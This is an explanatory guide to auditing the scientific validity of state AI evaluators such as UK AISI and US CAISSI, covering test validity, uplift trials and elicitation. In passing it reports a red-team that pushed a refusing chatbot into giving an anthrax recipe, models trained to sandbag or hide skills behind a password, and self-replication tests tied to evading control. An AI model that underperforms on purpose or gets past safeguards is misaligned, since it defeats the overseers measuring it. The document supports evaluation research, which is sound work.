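# How to audit the scientific validity of a government AI evaluator

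## State AI testing bodies and what an audit of one must establish

A state evaluator is a government body that tests advanced AI models and reports on what they can do. Its staff look mainly for abilities that would help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological and chemical weapons. A dangerous-capability finding is a statement by the evaluator, in public or inside government, that a model can or cannot do such a thing. Ministers, companies and other governments act on these findings, and few of them could repeat the tests. An audit of a state evaluator is an attempt by people outside it to establish whether its findings are reliable enough to act on.

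The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) opens with four experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. Other tests are long practical exercises, such as attempting a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours.

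*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave two reasons for a government to test AI models itself. First, most evaluations of the best models took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Second, tests that touch on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. The first problem now applies to the AI Safety Institute (AISI) too, because secrecy keeps outsiders from verifying some of its results.

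An evaluator can test a model before its release only if the developer grants access, which developers usually do by voluntary agreement. DSIT (2026) reported that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers. Those agreements are fragile. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI has no legal power to compel a company to share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI regained access only after 17 days. By 12 October, AISI was testing the latest generation of models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). An evaluator that depends on voluntary access has a reason to keep developers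 friendly, so an auditor should check whether the access agreements give a company any say over what the evaluator publishes.

Anyone can download and run open-weight models without permission. The AI Security Institute found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An outside laboratory can try to reproduce that result using the same weights.

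### AISI and CAISSI

The British government founded AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. DSIT housed it until July 2026, when the prime minister broke up that department. AISI then moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of the British government, together with AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The officials who promote the technology and the scientists who test it now answer to the same department. This is not evidence of interference, but an auditor would record it, along with the fact that AISI's chief technology officer was also the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI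 Security Institute*, 2026).

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it receives £66 million per financial year and has more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced a further £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). AISI's powers are only advisory. According to its founding paper, it is not a regulator, takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and does not aim to designate any system as "safe". So even on AISI's own terms, a finding that a model failed a dangerous task does not certify that the model is safe.

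The Biden administration announced AISI's American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. It was placed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. An Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026), puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one eighth of AISI's. The center has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its reports. Like AISI, it has depended on companies' voluntary cooperation.

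CAISSI is formally part of the Commerce Department, but its line of command has become less clear. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, had earlier described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. The center's budget also matters to an auditor because it limits how many test runs and human comparison groups the center can pay for. A small sample in one of its findings may therefore reflect only a limited budget.

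The EU AI Office is the main exception on legal powers. It is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines. Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have bodies similar to AISI, according to The New York Times, and the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) adds South Korea. Australia opened a center in 2026 and signed a pact with Britain in May. AISI exchanges methods with its counterparts through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026).

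### Valid, reproducible, free of pressure

An audit must establish whether a finding is valid, whether someone else can reproduce it, and whether it was reached free of pressure. The three answers are independent. Suppose, for example, that a state evaluator announces that "Model K can break into a small company's network without human help", based on a test in which the model took control of 24 out of 40 simulated networks.

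Those simulated networks may have had no defenders and may have run software with holes that real companies patched years ago. The finding would then be invalid, because the test would have little bearing on a company that patches its software and watches its systems. This would be true even if another laboratory ran the same tasks and also got 24, and no official had interfered.

Alternatively, suppose the networks were faithful copies of real ones, including their defenses, and the claim is true. The team worked without interference but kept no record of its prompts or its computing budget, and the developer has since withdrawn that version of the model. Nobody can reproduce the figure of 24, so the evaluator cannot show that its claim is true.

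Political pressure can mislead the public even when the science is sound. Suppose the networks were realistic, the files are complete and a second laboratory confirms the 24. The evaluator also tested a domestic company's model, which took 25 networks, but a minister's office told the team to withhold that result. Both numbers are sound, yet the public learns of only one dangerous model. However, proof that an official pressured the team would not show the 24 to be wrong, and a team that faced no pressure may still have built a bad test.

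*Construct validity*, one of two kinds of validity, is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's December 2025 press release on AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, states that AI systems outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work. Those are different abilities, so a knowledge score presented as a measure of laboratory skill would lack construct validity.

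*Criterion validity* is the degree to which a test score predicts the real outcome that people care about. If professional testers, hired by companies to break into their own systems, get no more help on real networks from Model K than from a model that took over only 8 of the 40 simulated ones, the score has low criterion validity. Such evidence is hard to get, since nobody wants to wait for real attacks. The UK government did not claim to have it. Its press release said that the results came from controlled tests and were not an assessment of real-world risk.

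*Reproduction* means getting the same result from the same data, code and model. An analyst who runs the original scoring program on the saved records of the 40 attempts and counts 24 successes has reproduced the score. Reproducing it by running the model again is harder, because the model's output varies from one run to the next. *Replication* means getting a consistent result when another team runs a new test of the same claim. If a foreign institute builds 30 networks of its own and Model K takes over 17 of them, the institute has replicated the finding. Some disciplines swap the two words, so it is worth checking which meaning an author intends. A result can be reproduced exactly and still fail to replicate, for instance because the original 40 tasks resembled exercises in the model's training data.

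### How a finding comes about

The sentence about Model K depends on a series of decisions, and a mistake in any of them affects it. Somebody first *chose the threat*, in this case network intrusion. AISI's founding paper listed four areas for its early tests: misuse, harm to society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of control. No later stage can reveal a danger that nobody decided to look for, and the reasons for a gap will be in planning papers, if anywhere.

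The team then turns the threat into *tasks*. For Model K, these are 40 networks, each with a file that the model must copy to prove it got in. The size of the networks, the strength of their defenses, and how much information the model gets about them beforehand affect how hard the tasks are and how closely they resemble a real attack.

The auditor next examines the *test runs*. A model's results depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting its best performance through prompts, tools, time and computing budget. They also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and act in several steps. Evaluators normally cap the computing power a model may use in a run, and the AI Security Institute has shown that raising the caps changes measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve, and how fast the field appears to be advancing. Findings that a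 model cannot do a task are therefore less secure than findings that it can, because a bigger computing budget could overturn them but would not undo successes such as Model K's 24.

Each run produces a transcript, the full record of what the model read, wrote and did, and someone has to turn it into a *score*. A scoring rule has to determine how to score partial successes, such as when the model gets into the network but never finds the file, or completes 31 steps of a 32-step attack. The rule should preferably be set before anyone has seen the results.

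The audit next checks the *statistics*. A model that took 24 of 40 networks has a success rate of 60 percent, but if the networks are a random sample of their kind, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 45 to 74 percent. A rival model that took 20 of the networks would not be clearly weaker.

A careful result is most easily overstated in its wording. The AI Security Institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, and described the tests as covering abilities that a model would need in order to evade human control. A headline writer could shorten this to "AI can now copy itself", leaving out both the test setting and the word "need". The result in the invented case would be overstated in the same way if "took control of 24 of 40 simulated networks" became "can break into a small company's network".

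The last stage is the *decision to publish*, which covers who signs off, what they cut, and who reads the uncut version. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI's results inform its dealings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. The New York Times reports that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies.

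### Who can look, and at what

Outsiders start with the wording of a finding and perhaps some of its statistics, then work backwards to how it was produced, using whatever else they can get.

*Academics* mostly have access to the published report and the public tools. AISI's testing software, Inspect, is open source, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. A university group can repeat the whole test if the model is open-weight and the tasks are public. If the model is closed, the group can usually test only the released version, which may differ from the one the evaluator tested before release.

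*Other state evaluators* that take part in joint tests may see tasks and transcripts that nobody else sees. The British and American institutes, for example, jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and the AI Security Institute posted the results in November and December 2024. But such partners also share tools and methods, and neither would notice a flaw in a shared tool. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between evaluators that work independently.

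*Parliaments* can summon officials and ask for papers, but getting an answer takes persistence. A House of Commons committee asked in July 2026 to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, and waited almost two months for a reply. In a letter to AISI's director, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair objected that the date then offered fell during a recess. Members of the US Congress began asking in August why CAISSI's public reports had stopped. *Public auditors*, such as the UK's National Audit Office and the US Government Accountability Office, have legal rights to an agency's internal records. They usually audit spending and management, and would need to bring in specialists to judge a cyber test.

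Journalists rely on what staff choose to show or tell them. The New York Times withheld the name of the chatbot in the anthrax test for safety reasons, so its readers cannot check the result. The Associated Press learned of CAISSI's new reporting line from former officials who spoke anonymously. Such accounts can be good evidence of pressure on an evaluator, but they rarely settle questions about a scoring rule.

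*Developers* generally see more of an evaluator's work than any other outside party, because evaluators bring them the weaknesses they find to fix. Developers also know how their models were trained, which the evaluator may not. AISI describes its access to companies' development approaches as privileged, but The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. If the newspaper is right, only the company can answer even a basic question such as whether the test tasks were in Model K's training data, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

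## Whether the test measures the danger it is named for

To get from a test score, which counts solved tasks, to a warning about what people could do with biological weapons, an evaluator must make three inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. The evaluator first infers an *ability* from the score, for example that a model that answered a set of virology questions can troubleshoot virology experiments. The second inference is from ability to *uplift*, meaning that a person with the model will do better at a harmful task than they would with the tools they already had. The third is from uplift to *risk*, meaning more attacks or worse ones.

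UK AISI has published results at several points along this chain for biology. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures ability with two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in chemistry and one in biology. PhD holders scored 48 percent in chemistry and 38 percent in biology. By 2025 the best models scored up to 60 percent higher than the biology experts, which is a mark of about 61 percent. But the questions cover experiment design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge, and a biologist with a PhD knows one specialty better than the rest of biology, so a model could beat the experts' average through breadth alone. To rule this out, an auditor should request the scores by topic, along with the scores of experts who answered only within their own specialty.

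The evidence on uplift comes from non-experts who wrote protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. Those using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with a group using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI scores AI-written protocols on a ten-point feasibility rubric, and it checked the rubric by trying selected protocols in a real laboratory. This check is evidence of criterion validity, but its strength depends on which protocols AISI selected. If AISI tried only protocols that had scored well, it learned that high-scoring protocols can work but didn't test whether low-scoring ones fail, so the check could not rule out a rubric that gives every protocol a high score.

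Some public accounts claimed more than AISI's protocol-writing result shows. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AI makes a non-expert almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol, but AISI's figure refers to odds. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 54 percent, which is only 2.7 times as high. The UK government's press release went further by claiming that AI helps non-experts succeed at laboratory work, which is different from writing a protocol. For evidence on hands-on work, AISI refers to its own studies of people doing laboratory tasks, and says it aims to release more of the results in future. Outsiders are therefore least able to check the strongest claim in the press release, so an auditor should start by requesting those studies.

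How much risk uplift creates depends on who the attackers are and what is holding them back. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists what a dangerous-capability test should specify: the harmful outcome, the actor and the tools that actor already has, the bottleneck that the model removes, and the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. For the invented Model K, a planning paper might read: "A criminal group with two trained members and commercial scanning software needs three weeks to get into a small company's network. We would be concerned if the model cut this to two days." An auditor can compare the test with a statement like that. If the planning paper specifies only "cyber capability", nobody decided in advance what result would matter, and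 the evaluator could call almost any score alarming or reassuring.

### Faults in 445 benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well benchmark builders justify their tests. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model cut them to 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each one, they recorded what it was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring method and its builders' claims.

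Only 16.0 percent of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For the rest, a reader cannot tell whether a lead of a few points reflects a real difference or chance.

Many of the faults are in the definitions and the choice of tasks. More than a fifth of the papers never defined what they were measuring, and almost half of the definitions given were contested. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12 percent took all their tasks from conveniently available data, which can skew a test without its builders noticing. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam for students without calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score does not predict how the model handles harder ones.

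Other benchmarks accidentally measured something extra. About a fifth required answers in a fixed format, so a model that knew the answer but got the format wrong scored the same as one that knew nothing. In a test for dangerous capabilities, this makes a model look safer than it is.

Of the papers reviewed, 53.4 percent offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 31.2 percent compared it with a more realistic setting. These figures are somewhat uncertain, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers reached only moderate agreement (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They also cover academic benchmarks published up to 2024, not the private tests of AISI or CAISI, so an auditor can use them to decide which faults to look for but not to estimate how often a state evaluator commits them. Still, AISI is one of the institutions behind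 the review, which includes a checklist for test builders, so an auditor can fairly ask AISI to fill it in for its own tests.

Outsiders can run one check using only published scores. A test of virology skill should rank models in roughly the same order as other virology tests (*convergent validity*) and in a different order from tests of unrelated skills (*discriminant validity*). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies versions of these two checks, which psychologists devised for personality and intelligence tests, to 56 AI benchmarks. Some tests may fail the second check, since METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, notes that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across domains. If a "bioweapons" score ranks models just as a mathematics exam would, it may be measuring general ability rather than anything specific to bioweapons.

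Tests can also become less informative as models improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, a method that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. They found that many of the tasks no longer provide any information about the newest models. The recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks", but that relevance still needs evidence from people.

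### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such evidence from a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group, of 76 people, could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone worked alone, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

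The trial had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive through several transfers, assembling two pieces of circular DNA, producing a virus that biologists use to deliver genes, and measuring RNA. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The middle three tasks together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Completing all three was the main outcome, which the team had registered publicly before the trial began. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

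Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut a novice's chances by three quarters or multiplied them by two and a half. The team had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

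The AI group seemed to make more partial progress. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and 68.8 percent of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

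Question-and-answer tests had suggested a much larger effect. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the most involved. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Both the trial and this study offered o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so a difference between models is unlikely to explain the gap. The main difference was the type of work. In the computer study, the models often did better alone than the novices using them, so a participant could get a long way by passing on the model's answer, which isn't possible when the task is physical laboratory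 work.

The laboratory trial also undermines the common shortcut of asking experts how much a given score would help an attacker. Subject-matter experts and practiced forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish. They overestimated both figures and expected a large effect that did not appear.

An auditor reviewing an uplift trial should request the registered plan and every later change to it, and should check who funded the trial. Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for success in the virus task after the trial had ended, but before anyone knew which participants were in which group, and they disclosed the change. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, helped pay for the trial and had a seat on the advisory board that authorized publication. The researchers state that the funders had no authority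 over the design. Because the main outcome was registered early, it would also have been hard to hide a bad result by switching to a different measure.

### Why a null result expires

The trial ended in August 2025. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, according to METR, one of whose researchers was a senior author of the study. Whether its result applies to later models depends on why the novices failed. A better chatbot would help if they failed because of bad advice from the chatbot, but it would help little if they failed because they lacked hands-on practice.

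In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat records and laboratory notebooks. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND, a research institute. Before assembling DNA, participants had to choose the right fragments, a task done entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, which made the hands-on work look like the obstacle. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong fragments and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people started the hands-on work with a combination and a method that could have succeeded, so as many as 41 percent of them completed it (12 of 29), not 21 percent (12 of 56).

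The reanalysis found that the 2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. This shows that poor advice was part of the obstacle, and that the advice has improved. It does not prove that 2026 models would help novices finish, since the people who chose correctly may also have been the better experimenters. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

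Results can differ even between models of the same generation. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which tabulates uplift studies since 2023, lists one trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved performance by a factor of 2.53 and the smaller Sonnet 4 by a factor of 1.70.

Newer trials have not settled the matter. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that AISI commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three complete attacks, half of them with AI. Most differences between the two groups were not statistically significant, and nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points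 among technically trained participants. Half of the people with AI ran into refusals, so this trial measured models with their safeguards on, whereas the biology trial had switched the classifiers off. Someone who breaks the safeguards, or downloads a model without any, would get more help than the cyber trial measured.

The choice of comparison group can also change what "uplift" means. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with either Beam, the company's own model, or Kimi K3, a rival. The trial involved no laboratory work, and Reflection states that it was not statistically significant. Even a larger, more careful trial of this design would show only how much more Beam helps than Kimi K3. If both models helped an attacker greatly and equally, the measured uplift would be zero. Reflection is in the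 early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models.

Novices may be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Machines can also do some of the manual lab work. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write the control scripts for a liquid-handling robot, and in three laboratory experiments the robot assembled DNA with the expected sequences. The researchers checked the model's output against laboratory results, which is a good way to support a computer-based score.

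A METR author proposes running large laboratory trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that evaluators run on each new model. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, which AISI could afford but which would take almost a fifth of CAISI's annual budget. In the meantime, a published null result should name the models, the dates and the kind of user. For example, the biology trial supports the claim that the models of mid-2025 did not substantially increase novices' completion of the tasks tested, but not the broader claim that AI does not help people make viruses.

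### Error rates in forensic science

Crime laboratories went through a similar argument. For decades, fingerprint examiners testified, on the basis of training and experience, that they could match a print to one person with certainty. In 2009 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. It concluded that nobody had rigorously shown that any forensic method except nuclear DNA analysis could consistently link evidence to a specific person with a high degree of certainty. It also recommended creating a federal forensic institute independent of law enforcement, but Congress never did so.

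In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of outside scientists, separated two requirements for a forensic method. A method has *foundational validity* if studies have shown that it gives repeatable, reproducible and accurate results, and have measured how often it goes wrong. It has *validity as applied* if the examiner in a particular case could use the method properly and did so. An examiner's long experience doesn't establish either kind of validity, because examiners rarely learn which of their past matches were wrong.

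For methods that rest on human judgment, PCAST wanted black-box studies, in which researchers give many examiners pairs of samples and count the mistakes. The researchers know which pairs come from the same source, but the examiners don't. PCAST found two suitable studies of fingerprints. In the FBI study, examiners declared a false match in about 1 in 604 comparisons of prints from different people, excluding inconclusive answers. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 306. In a study by the Miami-Dade police, the rate was 1 in 24 and could be as high as 1 in 18. Most of the Miami-Dade errors may have been clerical, and without those the rate falls to about 1 in 140. PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as foundationally valid, but warned that jurors would probably not expect so many errors. It found bite-mark analysis far from meeting the standard.

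Attorney General Loretta Lynch announced in 2016 that the Justice Department, which prosecutes cases and oversees the FBI's laboratory, would not adopt PCAST's recommendations on which evidence courts should admit. The FBI complained that PCAST had disregarded published studies. PCAST asked for further studies and reported in a 2017 addendum that the department had none to add. In January 2021 the department published a longer reply. It denied that comparing patterns by eye is a form of measurement science, that PCAST's list of design requirements is the only way to validate a method, and that black-box studies are the only way to establish an error rate.

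The last two objections have some merit. A rate from one study may not apply to another laboratory with different examiners and harder prints, and the two fingerprint studies differ by a factor of 25. But this is a reason to run more such studies, in each laboratory and with realistic samples, rather than go without a rate. The department never offered a better way to find out how often an examiner is wrong when nobody knows the true answer.

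### A known-answer study of a state evaluator

State evaluators are in much the same position as fingerprint examiners were before those studies. They can describe their methods at length, but they have no figure for how often they declare a harmless model dangerous or a dangerous one harmless. One way to measure these error rates is to have them test models whose abilities someone else already knows.

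An outside body would alter copies of several open-weight models. Some copies would get extra training in a particular skill, some would lack the skill, and some would have it but hide it. All three are feasible. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) removed texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data and produced a model that knew little about the subject but was otherwise about as capable. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password.

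The skill should be a harmless stand-in, since nobody should build a model with bioweapons expertise just to check a test. For network intrusion, it could be breaking into an invented operating system that no other model has read about. The organizers also need to establish which models have the skill without using the kind of test they are checking, or the study will be circular. They could have volunteers attempt the task with each model and see who succeeds.

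The evaluator would then receive the models under neutral names, ideally mixed in with its ordinary work, and report on each using the words it uses for ministers, "can", "cannot" or "inconclusive". The outside body would keep the key to the names and publish how often the evaluator wrongly answered "can" and how often it wrongly answered "cannot". The outside body should report inconclusive answers separately, since an evaluator could otherwise get a perfect record by giving definite answers only on the easy models.

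The study would need many models. If an evaluator examines 20 models that lack the skill and raises no false alarms, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Getting that upper limit below 5 percent takes 59 models without a false alarm, and 59 copies of the same original would not count as 59 because they would share its quirks. A skill trained into a small model may also be easier to find than one that emerged by itself in a much larger model, so the measured error rate would probably be too low.

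AISI has already tried a version of this on its own researchers. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones did. Although the result is uncomfortable for an evaluator, publishing it makes AISI's other findings easier to trust, because readers learn something about where its methods fail.

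Even a good error rate would be evidence only of foundational validity. To assess validity as applied, an auditor would check the records of the actual case to see whether the team that tested Model K used the same tasks and effort as the study, and staff with the same training.

### DualChem as an exercise

In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that DualChem has 600 realistic questions, which experts curated and PhD-level evaluators reviewed. The questions cover areas such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, and could serve good or bad ends. Scale tested about 30 models. They got about half of the questions right, and the best reached roughly 67 percent.

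Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice can get from a model. The published scores measure only how accurately models answer questions. Measuring uplift would require comparing novices who have a model with novices who don't. If the novices without a model could find the same answers in a textbook, a score of 67 percent would mean no uplift. The biology trial is a reason for caution even where the computer-based gains are large.

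The scores are also hard to interpret as a measure of ability, because DualChem is meant to test both models' knowledge of chemistry and whether their safeguards work. An auditor needs to know how Scale scored refusals. If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, a model that could answer every question but refuses could get the same score as one that could answer none. Scale found that models answered most of the questions even when they identified them as dual-use, which limits the problem but does not remove it. An auditor would also benefit from seeing working chemists' scores and a breakdown that separates questions bearing on chemical weapons from the rest, since the one example Scale's research lead gave FedScoop was about how to synthesize a protein.

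According to Scale, the government chose chemistry as the benchmark's subject and the company contributed its experience in building tests. Scale has a commercial interest in the benchmark looking useful, because it sells testing services to governments and private companies, and it told FedScoop that it could repeat the exercise in any domain the government cares about. Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought a 49 percent stake in Scale in 2025, so an auditor should find out whether Meta's models are among the 30 and who at either company can see the questions. Scale sensibly keeps the data private so that models cannot train on it, but this also prevents outside chemists from judging the questions unless Scale or CAISSI gives them access.

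## Whether the test was run properly

An evaluator can choose the right test and still get a wrong answer by running it badly. Some faults make a model look weaker than it is, so a government may not worry about the model when it should. Others make it look stronger. The direction of the error determines which conclusions are in doubt. Model K's 24 successes would still count if its computing budget had been too small, but not if it had copied the answers from a website.

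### Why "cannot" is harder to support than "can"

A few genuine successes are enough to show that a model can do a task. To show that it can't, an evaluator would have to rule out every prompt, tool and computing budget that might have produced a success, which is impossible. The evaluator can therefore report only that the model failed under the conditions tested, after a given amount of effort.

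Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, lists the methods its testers used: rewording prompts, adjusting the model's settings, giving it extra training on similar tasks, breaking its safeguards and building a better scaffold. AISI acknowledged that it was still far from being able to claim that these methods drew out as much as a well-motivated attacker could. It also had little confidence that its quickest tests, which took a few days, captured a model's most advanced abilities. So an auditor who reads that a model "cannot" do something should find out how long the team tried. A stronger check is to give an outside team the same model and tasks for two weeks, since a single genuine success would refute the finding.

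Elicitation can also inflate a result if testers keep refining a prompt on the same tasks they later score, because the prompt ends up tailored to those tasks. AISI avoids this by using separate tasks for elicitation and scoring. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) asks evaluators to record every change they make to a test, the reason for it and its effect on the results. An auditor can use that record to see whether the team tuned on the tasks it scored, and whether it worked as hard on one model as on another.

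Even a careful finding that models cannot do a task may soon be out of date. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that no model had completed AISI's simulated network "Cooling Tower" until May 2026, when a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic had announced the model only a month earlier.

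### Reading a budget curve

A token budget that is too small has the same effect as weak elicitation, but it is easier to detect because an evaluator can run the test at several budgets and plot the results. Suppose Model K takes 6 of the 40 networks with 1 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), 11 with 2 million, 17 with 4 million and 24 with 8 million. Each doubling adds five to seven networks, with no sign of leveling off, so 24 is a minimum estimate of what the model can do. If the results were instead 14, 21, 24 and 24, the curve would have leveled off, and a larger budget would probably not help much.

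A flat curve shows the ceiling only for the scaffold the evaluator used, and a better scaffold could raise the whole curve. The curve may also be flat for a trivial reason, such as an agent that gives up after 4 million tokens and never uses the rest of its budget. The transcripts show how each failed run ended. If most failed runs stopped only when the budget ran out, the cap was limiting the model's performance.

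CAISI published no such curve in its May 2026 report on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. It set one fixed budget for each test in which the model worked as an agent, so a reader can't tell whether scores were still rising at that budget. CAISI acknowledged that its scores on one of the tests, SWE-bench Verified, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffold and budget.

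### Contaminated and broken tests

Contamination makes a model look stronger, because the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. The usual check is to compare the model's scores on public tasks with its scores on private tasks of similar difficulty.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, as the research group Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training (contamination), which raises scores, and many of the grading tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

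CAISI still used SWE-bench Verified in April 2026, but to its credit it also used PortBench, its own private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 34 on PortBench, a discrepancy readers would not have seen if CAISI had reported only the older benchmark. Contamination could explain why the gaps differ, but so could the different skills the two tests require.

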